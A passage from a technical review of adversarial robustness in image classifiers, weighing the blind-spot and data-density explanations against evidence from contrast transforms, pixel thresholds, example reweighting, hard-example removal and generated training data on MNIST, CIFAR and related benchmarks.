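Attack success rises with divergence. It does not follow clean accuracy, since MNIST was easier to attack than Fashion-MNIST even though it is easier to classify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works better when the data are more concentrated and leave fewer blind spots.

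Three data sets are weak evidence for this, because two unrelated rankings of three items agree by chance one time in six. The normalised distance also ranks MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in the opposite order.

The ranking also depends on the budgets. Zhang and colleagues gave Fashion-MNIST a third of MNIST's budget because a larger one would have made the network much less accurate. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, trained and attacked networks on both data sets in the same way, apparently with a budget of 0.3 for each. PGD reduced accuracy from 81.2% to 65.3% on Fashion-MNIST and from 99.2% to 95.1% on MNIST. PGD therefore succeeded on about 20% of the correctly classified Fashion-MNIST images but only 4% of the MNIST ones, the reverse of the order in the table.

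The divergence may partly measure overfitting. CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same collection, so their true distributions should be almost identical. A network can still give them different features because it has fitted only the training images. One of Ding and colleagues' PGD-trained networks had 90.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images and 43.2% on test images. Overfitting on this scale could explain why the CIFAR-10 divergence is so much larger with adversarially trained features.

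Data sets also differ in ways that have little to do with density. Ding and colleagues moved the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images towards 0 or 1, which keeps the objects recognisable, and trained and tested new networks on the altered images. At one fairly strong setting, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.4%, while the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks fell only from 95.0% to 92.9%. The change moves images further apart in pixel space, so robustness improved as the data became sparser by that measure. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still describes this sensitivity to the data distribution as a critical finding.

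Zhang and colleagues infer that adversarial training cannot scale to data with a high intrinsic dimension, because no practical number of samples would cover such data. This follows only if robustness requires coverage. Even *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), which proves robustness for sufficiently dense samples, notes that sparser samples would be enough on some surfaces.

### Distance from the decision boundary

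*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) defines a network's robustness at a point as the distance from that point to the nearest decision boundary. Every vulnerable image is therefore close to a boundary by definition, so this closeness doesn't explain why a test image far from the training data is vulnerable. The network may have placed the boundary badly for lack of nearby training data, or the image may be ambiguous, in which case even a good classifier would have a boundary there.

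Distance in feature space can't easily separate these explanations. Training pushes the features of each class into a cluster away from the boundary, so a test image that falls between two clusters is both far from the training images and close to the boundary. For example, if the training images of two classes cluster at (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the network predicts the class with the larger feature, a test image at (5, 5) is on the boundary and about 7.1 units from each cluster.

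| Features of the test image | Distance from the nearest cluster | Distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| (6, 4) | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| (15, 0) | 5.0 | 10.6 |

The image at (6, 4) fits the blind-spot account, but the one at (15, 0) is almost as isolated and much further from the boundary. If most distant test images resemble the one at (6, 4), attack success will rise with distance even if gaps in the training data don't cause the increase. A fairer test would compare near and distant images that the network classifies with the same confidence. It would also compare images within each class, because some classes may be both more spread out and harder to classify.

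Evidence from other measures of isolation is ambiguous in the same way. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) used five scores for how well a data set represents each of its images. One was the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Another was how much the network's output for an image changed after further training on data without that image. The others used a network's confidence, the agreement among several networks, and whether networks still classified the image correctly when training limited what they could learn from any single example.

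The five scores correlated strongly with one another on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so poorly represented images tended to be easier to attack. On the three smaller data sets, the size of the perturbation correlated especially strongly with the retraining score. Carlini and colleagues suggest this is because both measure distance from the decision boundary. None of the five scores directly measures how many training images are nearby.

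The MNIST digit 1 was an exception. Networks classified it with very high confidence, but small perturbations could change the prediction. Images of a 1 are mostly similar thin strokes, so they are probably close together. If so, an image can be fragile even where the data are dense.

### Changes in contrast and brightness

For the other part of the study, Zhang and colleagues looked for blind spots by changing every pixel value of a test image $x$:

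$$x'=\alpha x+\beta$$

Pixel values here run from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white). An α below 1 lowers the contrast, and a positive β brightens the image. With α = 0.9 and β = 0, for example, black becomes −0.45 and white becomes 0.45, and the digit remains easy to read. The transformed image is the starting point for an attack. It is not yet an adversarial example, because the network still classifies it correctly.

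Lower contrast makes a fixed perturbation budget larger relative to the difference between black and white. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report attack success with the budget multiplied by α. The table gives their MNIST results.

| α | β | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success, budget 0.3 | Attack success, budget 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
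| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

Accuracy before the attack hardly changes, but attack success rises sharply. At α = 0.9 and β = 0, most of the rise comes from the relatively larger budget, since scaling the budget reduces attack success from 75.2% to 15.2%. With β = 0.05, attack success is still 82.5% after scaling.

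With a scaled budget, the transformed images are no harder to defend than the originals. A program could reverse the transformation, clip the result to the valid range and pass it to the same network. The attacker would then have the same options as on the original images, so attack success should return to 9.7%. The transformed images still contain all the information needed to classify them, so the high success rates come from what the network learned.

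Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two kinds of certified defence. The first, by Wong and Kolter, trains a network to lower an upper bound on the loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. The second is the distributionally robust training of Sinha and colleagues, tested with a budget of 2 in straight-line distance. All budgets in the table are scaled.

| Training and data set | Original images | α = 0.9, β = 0 | α = 0.9, β = 0.05 |
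|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Fashion-MNIST (budget 0.1) | 6.4% | 19.15% | 55.95% |
| Wong and Kolter, MNIST (budget 0.1) | 2.15% | 15.4% | 80.7% |
| Wong and Kolter, Fashion-MNIST (budget 0.1) | 6.85% | 24.65% | 65.2% |
| Sinha and colleagues, MNIST | 12.2% | 31.55% | 45.6% |
| Sinha and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 31.4% | 51.8% | 62.85% |

Accuracy before the attack changed by less than one percentage point in every row. Zhang and colleagues also report that attack success rose with distance on CIFAR-10 for a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method. These results show that a certified training method can produce a network whose robustness depends heavily on contrast and brightness. They do not invalidate any certificate, because Wong and Kolter's certificate applies to one input at a time, and a successful attack on a transformed image means that the network had no valid certificate for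 that image.

By Zhang and colleagues' own measure, the transformed images are hardly any further from the training data than the originals, so the test does not show that low density causes the failures. They compared the distances of original and transformed images, using α = 0.7 for MNIST and α = 0.9 for Fashion-MNIST, both with β = 0, and found almost the same distribution for each. Yet attack success on MNIST had risen from 9.7% to 98.6%, or to 82.45% with the scaled budget. They conclude that distance cannot reliably detect blind-spot attacks. But by their definition, a blind-spot image must be far from every training example in feature space, and these images do not seem to be.

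The definition of the true data distribution also matters. MNIST digits have black backgrounds, so digits on grey almost never occur in that distribution, though people can read them easily. The experiment therefore tests a shift away from the training distribution, whereas the comparison by distance tested rare images within it.

### Pixel thresholds

The structure of the MNIST network suggests a more specific explanation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports an inspection of two robust MNIST networks, including the one that Zhang and colleagues attacked. Of the 32 filters in the first layer, each network used only three, and each of these applied a threshold to single pixels:

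$$\max(0,\ a\,x-b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are learned constants. The output is 0 for every pixel value below $b/a$, so the filter removes any perturbation that keeps a dark pixel below that threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.32 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attack with a budget of 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past it. With α = 0.9 and β = 0, the background starts at 0.05, and the same attack can raise it to 0.35, so the filter lets the perturbation through.

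If thresholds are responsible, attack success should depend on the highest value a background pixel can reach. On the 0-to-1 scale, the background of a transformed image has the value (1 − α)/2 + β, and the attack can raise it by up to the budget. To test this explanation, the next table sorts the published MNIST results by the sum of the background value and the budget.

| Highest background value | Attack success |
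|---|---|
| 0.30 (original images) | 9.7% |
| 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.35 | 75.2% |
| 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 0.40 (two settings) | 93.65% and 94.85% |
| 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.45 | 98.6% |
| 0.50 or more (three results) | 99.55% to 99.95% |

Attack success never falls as the highest background value rises, although the rows mix different contrasts, brightnesses and budgets. White pixels seem to matter less. They stay fully white in the settings with a positive β, so the attack cannot darken them further than it could in training, but it still succeeds on at least 82.5% of images. Attack success on Wong and Kolter's MNIST network follows the same pattern, rising from 2.15% at a background value of 0.10 to 86.35% at 0.20.

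Part of this pattern is expected, because a lighter background and a larger budget should both make attacks easier. But robustness also collapses on original images when only the budget grows. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) attacked a PGD-trained MNIST network with a budget of 0.35 instead of the 0.3 used in training. A version that also rounded pixels to black or white had 87.13% robust accuracy, more than double the plain network's, which puts the plain network below 44%. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's tests, a published PGD-trained network had 2.6% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. These were ordinary test images, so their position relative to the training data cannot explain the collapse.

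Other work also links robustness on MNIST to thresholding. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) found that the leading defence against limited pixel changes was not much better than rounding each pixel to black or white. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* reports that networks with a fixed thresholding layer needed far fewer training samples to become robust.

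Thresholds are not the whole explanation, though. The 2017 inspection also covered later layers, and the researchers tried to build the features they found into networks by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found no consistent relation between the number of thresholding filters and a network's performance or gradient masking.

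Gradient masking may still explain part of the increase in attack success. Below the threshold, a filter's output does not change with the pixel value, so its gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction. A lighter background moves pixels closer to the threshold or past it, where the gradient becomes useful. The 9.7% rate on original images could therefore be too low, although it is close to the result of the strongest attack known at the time.

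In the closest available control, Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of MNIST images with the same formula and β = 0, then trained and tested networks on the resulting images. With α between 0.932 and 0.970, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 was between 94.6% and 95.5%, compared with 95.1% on the original images. For MNIST images rounded to black and white, it was 98.5% at α = 0.79. Low contrast is therefore not a problem in itself if training includes it.

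These control results fit the claim that robustness depends on the training data. They do not show that sparse regions are the weakness, because Ding and colleagues replaced the whole training set instead of filling a gap in it. A network trained on low-contrast images could learn a different threshold. The contrast test supports the narrower conclusion that the MNIST network stops being robust once pixel changes slightly exceed the largest ones used in training, even for ordinary images.

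### Other measures of density and distance

Several other studies of density described in the survey *It Is All About Data* use the term differently. According to the survey, Shafahi and colleagues measure a class's density by the maximum of its probability density. Simple images with plain backgrounds are denser by this measure because neighbouring pixels often share a value. Even after Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images to the same number of pixels as CIFAR-10 images, MNIST remained denser and networks trained on it remained more robust. Image size therefore cannot be the only cause of the difference in robustness, but the two data sets still differ in content and pixel values.

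Naseer and colleagues, also in the survey, report that differences in density between classes predict differences in robustness better than the number of samples per class does. But they identify low-density classes by finding which ones a network misclassifies after the smallest perturbations. Because they infer low density from vulnerability, their result cannot independently confirm that low density makes a class vulnerable.

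Local intrinsic dimension describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by 4, the local dimension is 2, and if it multiplies it by 1,024, the dimension is 10. When the dimension is high, many samples lie at almost the same distance from the point, so a small perturbation can change which one is nearest. According to the survey, Amsaleg and colleagues show that this makes nearest-neighbour classifiers easier to attack. The survey associates a high local dimension with more samples close to the point, which would make crowded regions more vulnerable. This may not apply to neural networks, which do not classify by copying a neighbour's label.

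The distance between classes may also help explain differences in robustness. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy generally rose with this distance, but they also constructed data sets with the same distance and different robustness. At a distance of 7.12, robust accuracy was 91.3% for slightly blurred MNIST digits, 94.6% for digits with reduced contrast and 98.6% for black-and-white digits with reduced contrast. *Mixed Perturbation* (2024) uses a related measure, the average distance between images of different classes, to interpret its results on five data sets. This average describes a whole data set, so it cannot show which test images are isolated.

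*Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) uses "sparsity" to refer to the large regions of input space that contain no valid data. Networks can place their boundaries in these regions in many ways without affecting clean accuracy, and some of these boundaries come close to the data. This could make even an image in a dense region vulnerable, because an attacker can move it into a region without data. The data sparsity hypothesis differs in this way from the blind-spot hypothesis, which concerns where the original image lies.

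Paknezhad and colleagues see support for their hypothesis in work that generates perturbations from relations between the samples in a batch, though they add that this approach does not ensure coverage of a large area around the data. Their description fits feature scattering, and that method's results under AutoAttack make it weak support.

### Coupled methods and distant images

If coupled perturbations fill gaps in the training data, they should help most on test images far from that data. The original papers and the AutoAttack evaluations report the accuracy of feature scattering and ATLD over whole test sets, which cannot show whether this happens. A method could improve on distant images and get worse on the rest, with little change in the average.

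Feature scattering has lower robust accuracy than PGD training on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack (36.64% versus 44.04%), but it could still be more robust on test images far from the training data. Suppose these distant images make up a quarter of the test set, and robust accuracy on them is 20% with PGD training and 30% with feature scattering. To match the overall figures, robust accuracy on the other images would have to be about 52% with PGD training and 39% with feature scattering. Feature scattering would then gain 10 points on distant images and lose about 13 points on the others.

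Testing this would require attacking both networks with AutoAttack and comparing their accuracy on the same images, grouped by distance from the training data. The distances should come from a separate network, because feature scattering directly changes how its own network arranges features. Comparing images that a separate network classifies with similar confidence would help distinguish better coverage from a general shift of the decision boundary.

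## Experiments that change which data are covered

Isolated test images are easier to attack, but they may also be more ambiguous, so the correlation does not show that sparse data cause the weakness. Changing the training data and retraining the network is a more direct test. If sparse data are the cause, adding training images to a sparse region should make test images there more robust. Giving more weight to the few training images already there might also help. Researchers have tried removing, reweighting and adding images, mostly to raise average robust accuracy. They usually identify rare images by how training responds to them, not by the distance to their neighbours.

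### Rare images

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, identify rare images by their memorisation value. This is the probability that a network classifies a training image correctly after training on the full training set, minus that probability when the image is left out of training. If the two probabilities are 95% and 30%, the value is 0.65. Xu and colleagues call a training image atypical if its value exceeds 0.15, as it does for about 40% of CIFAR-100, and typical if its value is below 0.02. A test image is atypical if removing one atypical training image of its class lowers the probability of classifying it correctly by more than 0.15.

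Two networks were trained with PGD on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. By the end, the larger network classified almost all the atypical training images correctly, even under attack. During training, accuracy on clean atypical test images rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy on them stayed near 10%. The table gives the smaller network's results from a later comparison, under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

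| Training | Typical, clean | Typical, robust | Atypical, clean | Atypical, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, most robust checkpoint | 90.6% | 59.0% | 29.5% | 7.7% |
| PGD, checkpoint with the best clean accuracy | 88.3% | 51.0% | 40.1% | 8.3% |
| TRADES | 88.9% | 57.1% | 37.3% | 10.9% |

At the most robust checkpoint, the attack succeeds on about 74% of the atypical images that the network classifies correctly and on 35% of the typical ones. The blind-spot account predicts this difference. However, test images count as atypical when their correct classification depends on a single training image, so many of them probably lie close to the decision boundary anyway.

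In another experiment, Xu and colleagues adversarially trained networks on all the typical images plus none, 20% or all of the atypical ones. Without atypical images, the smaller network had 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. Adding all of them lowered these figures to 85% and 44%. Adding them in ordinary training caused no such loss. Including atypical images in adversarial training therefore seems to make networks less robust on typical images while improving robustness on atypical ones only a little.

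Xu and colleagues suggest that the harmful images are those that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. A network that memorises this plate may confuse apples with plates. They support this by reporting that the cosine distance between the features of different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when training included the atypical images. But the formula they print is for cosine similarity, and a fall in similarity would mean that the classes had moved apart.

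The proposed remedy, benign adversarial training, gives less weight to atypical images that the network confidently misclassifies. It also adds a loss that separates the features of typical images by class. Of its two versions, the one that did better on atypical images raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 56.9% to 59.5%. Overall robust accuracy did not change, and robust accuracy on atypical images was still only 8.7%.

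### Hard images

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often the network misclassified them during training. They removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images and tested the networks with the adaptive attack of Liu and colleagues.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
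| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest 20% of the data raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points. Removing more than that reduced the gain, as did using smaller perturbation budgets.

Lee and colleagues first trained the networks on the full data set, then removed the images at about the time of the first learning-rate cut, when robust overfitting usually begins. The gain may therefore come from less overfitting in the later passes. In the same paper, three methods that reduce robust overfitting without removing images reached 52.84% to 53.49%, close to the result of removing the hardest images.

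Robust accuracy on rare test images could also have fallen despite the overall gain. Suppose these images make up a tenth of the test set, and their robust accuracy falls from 8% to 0 when training leaves out similar images. This lowers overall robust accuracy by only 0.8 points, so a gain of 2.6 points on the other images would still produce the measured improvement.

Other experiments show that a network can learn little robustness from hard images alone. A network trained with PGD on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% robust accuracy, and the robust figure is below the 10% expected from guessing. A network trained on the 10,000 easiest reached 61.63% clean and 39.56% robust accuracy. Ordinary training reached about 78% clean accuracy with either set, so the hard images contain useful information that the network does not learn under adversarial training.

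Lee and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without the 5,000 hardest images. Robust accuracy on these images reached nearly 100% when they were included in training and was 0% when they were left out. They interpret this as memorisation. Part of the difference comes from selecting images that are already hard for networks to classify.

#### The theorem on hard images

To explain these results, Lee and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has a robust feature, $d$ weak features and a memorisation feature. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the table gives the average of each feature.

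| | Robust feature | Weak features | Memorisation feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal input | $\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ | 0 |
| Hard input, in training | 0 | $\beta\eta y$ | $\eta y$ |
| Hard input, new | 0 | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |

The constants satisfy $\beta\eta<\epsilon<\eta$, so an attacker can reverse the weak features but not the robust one. On a training set of $m$ normal and $n$ hard inputs, adversarial training gives the robust feature a weight proportional to $m$, the memorisation feature a weight proportional to $n$, and the weak features no weight. The robust accuracies are then

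$$\text{normal:}\ \Pr\Big[\tfrac{1}{Z}\tfrac{m}{m+n}\,\mathcal N(\eta-\epsilon,1)+by>0\Big],\qquad \text{hard:}\ \Pr\Big[\tfrac{1}{Z}\tfrac{n}{m+n}\,\mathcal N(\beta\eta-\epsilon,1)+by>0\Big]$$

where $\mathcal N$ is a normally distributed variable with the given average and variance, $Z$ scales the weights to length 1 and $b$ is a constant that the classifier adds to its score. The theorems state that both robust accuracies fall as $n$ grows, while clean accuracy on hard inputs rises.

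For example, suppose η = 2, β = 0.25, ε = 1 and $b$ = 0. The memorisation feature of a new hard input has an average of 0.5 in the correct direction, so the classifier is right 69% of the time. An attack moves the average to −0.5 and lowers accuracy to 31%.

The decline with $n$ depends on $b$. The classes are symmetric, so a natural value for $b$ is 0. The positive factors in front of $\mathcal N$ then do not affect the sign of the score, so robust accuracy on normal inputs in the example stays at 84% for any number of hard images. The printed formula also leaves out attacks on the memorisation feature of normal inputs. If the attacker can change that feature too, robust accuracy falls with $n$ even when $b$ is 0, to 77% when there is one hard image for every four normal ones.

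A more basic limitation is that the theorem assumes hard images have no robust feature at all, so under this assumption, training on more of them could not make the network robust on similar images. The theorem therefore cannot show whether a sparse region of such images would become robust with more data.

#### Smoothing the labels of hard images

Real images do not divide neatly into normal and hard ones, so Lee and colleagues prefer to keep them all and smooth each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. The easiest image has a target probability of 100% for its correct class. If the hardest has 60%, an image half as difficult has 80%.

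On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy under the adaptive attack from 51.80% to 54.03%, while smoothing all labels by the same average amount gave 51.99%. On SVHN, accuracy under the adaptive attack rose from 35.20% to 42.01%. However, the SVHN network's accuracy under PGD was 76.53%, 34.5 points higher than under the adaptive attack. The gap was about 18 points for plain PGD training, so the smoothing makes PGD results even less reliable, as it did for feature scattering. The gains under the adaptive attack suggest that confident labels on hard images do some harm.

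### Unlearnable images and noise

Lee and Chung (2026) describe a possible mechanism for this harm in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. In adversarial distillation, a student network learns from the output probabilities of a robust teacher network instead of from fixed labels. A more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student, which Lee and Chung attribute to images that the student cannot learn robustly.

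One study trained 60 networks for each of four architectures, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and tested each network at its most robust checkpoint. A training image counts as unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks with that architecture misclassify it.

| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Share of the 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
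| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

Every row uses the same data, so sparsity alone cannot explain why the smallest architecture fails on almost six times as many images as the largest. Lee and Chung conclude that small networks cannot represent some of the features needed. But these are training images, so the larger networks may also have memorised more of them before the test.

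Their theory uses a simplified two-layer student. Each image has one patch with a useful feature and several patches of random noise. Most images contain a feature that the student can use, while the unlearnable ones contain a feature to which it cannot respond. Let $z$ be the student's score for the correct class, $t$ the teacher's score, and σ the function that turns a score into a probability. The loss on a perturbed image is

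$$\sigma(t)\,\log(1+e^{-z})+\sigma(-t)\,\log(1+e^{z})$$

The loss is lowest when $z=t$. If the teacher is uncertain about an unlearnable image, $t$ is 0, and the student can minimise the loss by staying uncertain too. If $t$ is 4, the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 98%, and training pushes the student's score towards 4. The student does not respond to the useful feature in this image, so it can raise the score only by fitting the image's noise patches. Lee and Chung prove that this memorised noise eventually overpowers the useful feature the student learned from other images. Ordinary labels act like a completely confident teacher, because with them the loss keeps falling as $z$ increases.

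The proof allows only a few unlearnable images, at most on the order of the logarithm of the patch dimension, whereas there were thousands in the experiments. It also covers robustness only on new images with the learnable feature. Like the theorem on hard images, it explains how a few unhelpful images can damage robustness elsewhere, but not what would make such images robust. Lee and Chung also report that, in experiments on real images, the teacher's uncertainty on unlearnable images is a strong indicator of the student's robustness.

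### More weight on vulnerable images

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) takes the opposite approach and gives vulnerable images more weight. According to *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), even large networks lack the capacity to fit all adversarial examples, so training should concentrate on images near the decision boundary. GAIRAT estimates the distance to the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps for which the network still classifies the image correctly. With a search of $K$ steps, the weight of the image's loss is

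$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

before rescaling within the batch. With λ = 0 and ten steps, an image that the network misclassifies after three steps has a weight of 0.98, and one that withstands seven has 0.02. The weighting starts only after an initial period of ordinary PGD training, since the boundary means little before then.

At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT raised accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 from 51.96% to 57.81%. Accuracy under PGD+, which uses five random starts of 40 steps each, rose from 51.28% to 55.61%. The paper acknowledges that GAIRAT performs better against some attacks than others.

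In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) found that a small change to PGD removes GAIRAT's advantage. They multiplied the network's class scores by 10 before computing the attack's loss, which changes the gradient but not the predictions. They retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and compared it with a public PGD-trained network. The unscaled figures in the table come from the GAIRAT paper's results at the last checkpoint.

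| Training | PGD-20 | PGD-20, scaled | PGD+ | PGD+, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

GAIRAT's worst result is almost 3 points below that of PGD training. Hitaj and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient masking that even 200 steps of ordinary PGD did not reveal.

Small differences between class scores could explain why scaling helps. If a network scores three classes at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is correct, the cross-entropy gradient weights the two wrong classes almost equally, in a ratio of 1.2 to 1. After scaling, the ratio is 7.4 to 1, so the attack concentrates on the higher-scoring wrong class. A PGD-trained network already has larger differences, and scaling them further leaves the attack with little gradient.

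GAIRAT therefore provides no good evidence that vulnerable images need more weight. It also did little for rare images in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. Its robust accuracy on atypical CIFAR-100 images was 8.2%, compared with 7.7% for PGD training, and the ordinary PGD attack used in that comparison probably overstates GAIRAT's robustness.

*Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) searches for the example weights that maximize the average loss, rather than setting them by a fixed rule, and trains the network against them. The paper reports better robustness than earlier reweighting methods and an improvement on the most vulnerable examples, though these again need not be isolated ones.

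### Perturbing only part of each batch

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, perturb only 20% or 30% of the images in each batch and train on the rest unchanged. Their method, AGAT, first makes a second version of every image by flipping, cropping, reshaping or partly erasing it. It then divides the change in the class scores by the change in the image:

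$$s_i=\frac{\|f_\theta(x_i)-f_\theta(\tilde x_i)\|_2}{\|x_i-\tilde x_i\|_2+\eta}$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the altered image and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if the scores change by 3 and the image by 10, $s_i$ is about 0.3. PGD then perturbs the images with the highest $s_i$. The table gives CIFAR-10 results under 50-step PGD.

| Training | Share perturbed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
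|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD training | 100% | 73.87% | 36.09% |
| Random selection | 20% | 71.44% | 31.95% |
| Smallest margin between classes | 20% | 73.56% | 31.92% |
| AGAT | 30% | 76.75% | 37.85% |
| AGAT | 20% | 74.40% | 38.49% |

AGAT also beat full PGD training on CIFAR-100 (18.74% against 14.21% when it perturbed 30% of the images) and came close to it on MNIST. Leaving 80% of the training images unperturbed lowered robustness by about 4 points when the perturbed images were chosen at random, but raised it by 2.4 points when AGAT chose them. The choice of images therefore mattered more than their number, which suggests that not every training image needs its own perturbed version to protect the region around it.

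However, the baseline is weak. Other PGD-trained networks exceed 50% on CIFAR-10 when training stops at the right time. Even without adversarial training, the network in this study reached only 83.46% clean accuracy, which suggests that training was short. AGAT may speed up learning without making the network more robust after full training. Asante and colleagues did not use AutoAttack in these comparisons, so gradient masking is also possible. On CIFAR-10, AGAT reduced training time only from 18.7 to 16.1 minutes.

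The score does not measure density either. An image in a crowded region can have a high score if the network reacts strongly to a crop or a flip. Asante and colleagues prove the score never exceeds the network's greatest local sensitivity, but the proof assumes the altered image stays in a small neighbourhood of the original, and flips and crops usually change many pixels by much more than 8/255. AGAT may also skip an image in one pass and perturb it in the next.

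### Unlabelled and generated images

Adding new images has raised robust accuracy far more than reweighting existing ones. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) added 500,000 images from a large collection of small web pictures to CIFAR-10. A classifier trained on the labelled images labelled the new ones, and the final network was trained adversarially on both sets. That network reached 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack.

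In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained generative models on the CIFAR-10 training set alone and used the generated images as extra training data. The best results came from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image in many small steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced it with a newer diffusion model that produces more realistic images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measured how robustness depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images.

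| Study | Extra data for CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 web images | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | Images from a diffusion model | 66.10% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | Images from a better diffusion model | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated images | 74% |

The networks also became larger, so the rise does not measure the effect of data alone. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, still gives 74% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training the network that reached it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The fitted trend levels off at about 90%, and the survey estimates that closing the gap would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

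More data may not close the rest of the gap to 100% accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some perturbations within the budget change an image enough that its original label is wrong. Even a perfect classifier would not give the original label for such an image, so these failures are not blind spots.

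Generated data also help Lipschitz-bounded networks, which limit how fast their output can change with the input. This limit makes it possible to certify that no perturbation of a given size changes a prediction. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, generated images raised certified accuracy by up to 8% in some cases. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, certified accuracy grew logarithmically with the size of the training set, rising by about 5% with each doubling.

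*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares CIFAR-10 training with zero to 50 million synthetic images and finds that scaling the data remains important. It reports further gains when the classifier also learns from the diffusion model's internal features, so some of the benefit of diffusion models comes from what they have learned about images rather than from the additional training points.

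### Whether new images reach sparse regions

A rise in average robust accuracy does not show which parts of the data distribution the new images cover. Carmon and colleagues selected the web images that a classifier most confidently assigned to one of the ten classes. This selection probably favours common kinds of images over rare ones.

A generator that reproduces its training distribution also draws most of its images from dense regions, but the number of images in sparse regions grows as it generates more. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows an unusual kind of aeroplane. The CIFAR-10 training set would then contain five such images. If the generator kept the same proportion, 300 million generated images would contain about 30,000, which is 6,000 times as many.

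These 30,000 images would fill gaps between the five training images only if the generator combines the shape of this kind of aeroplane with backgrounds and angles from other pictures. Depending on what it has learned from the five originals, it may instead produce near-copies of them, which add almost nothing, or leave this kind of aeroplane out.

Gowal and colleagues used nearest neighbours in feature space to examine whether generated images complement the training set. Images that repeat the training data lie close to training images, while useful additions should also lie close to unseen test images. The diffusion model did better on this measure than the other generators they tried. An average over all images can be good even when most of the generated ones fall in dense regions, so this result does not show how well they cover sparse regions.

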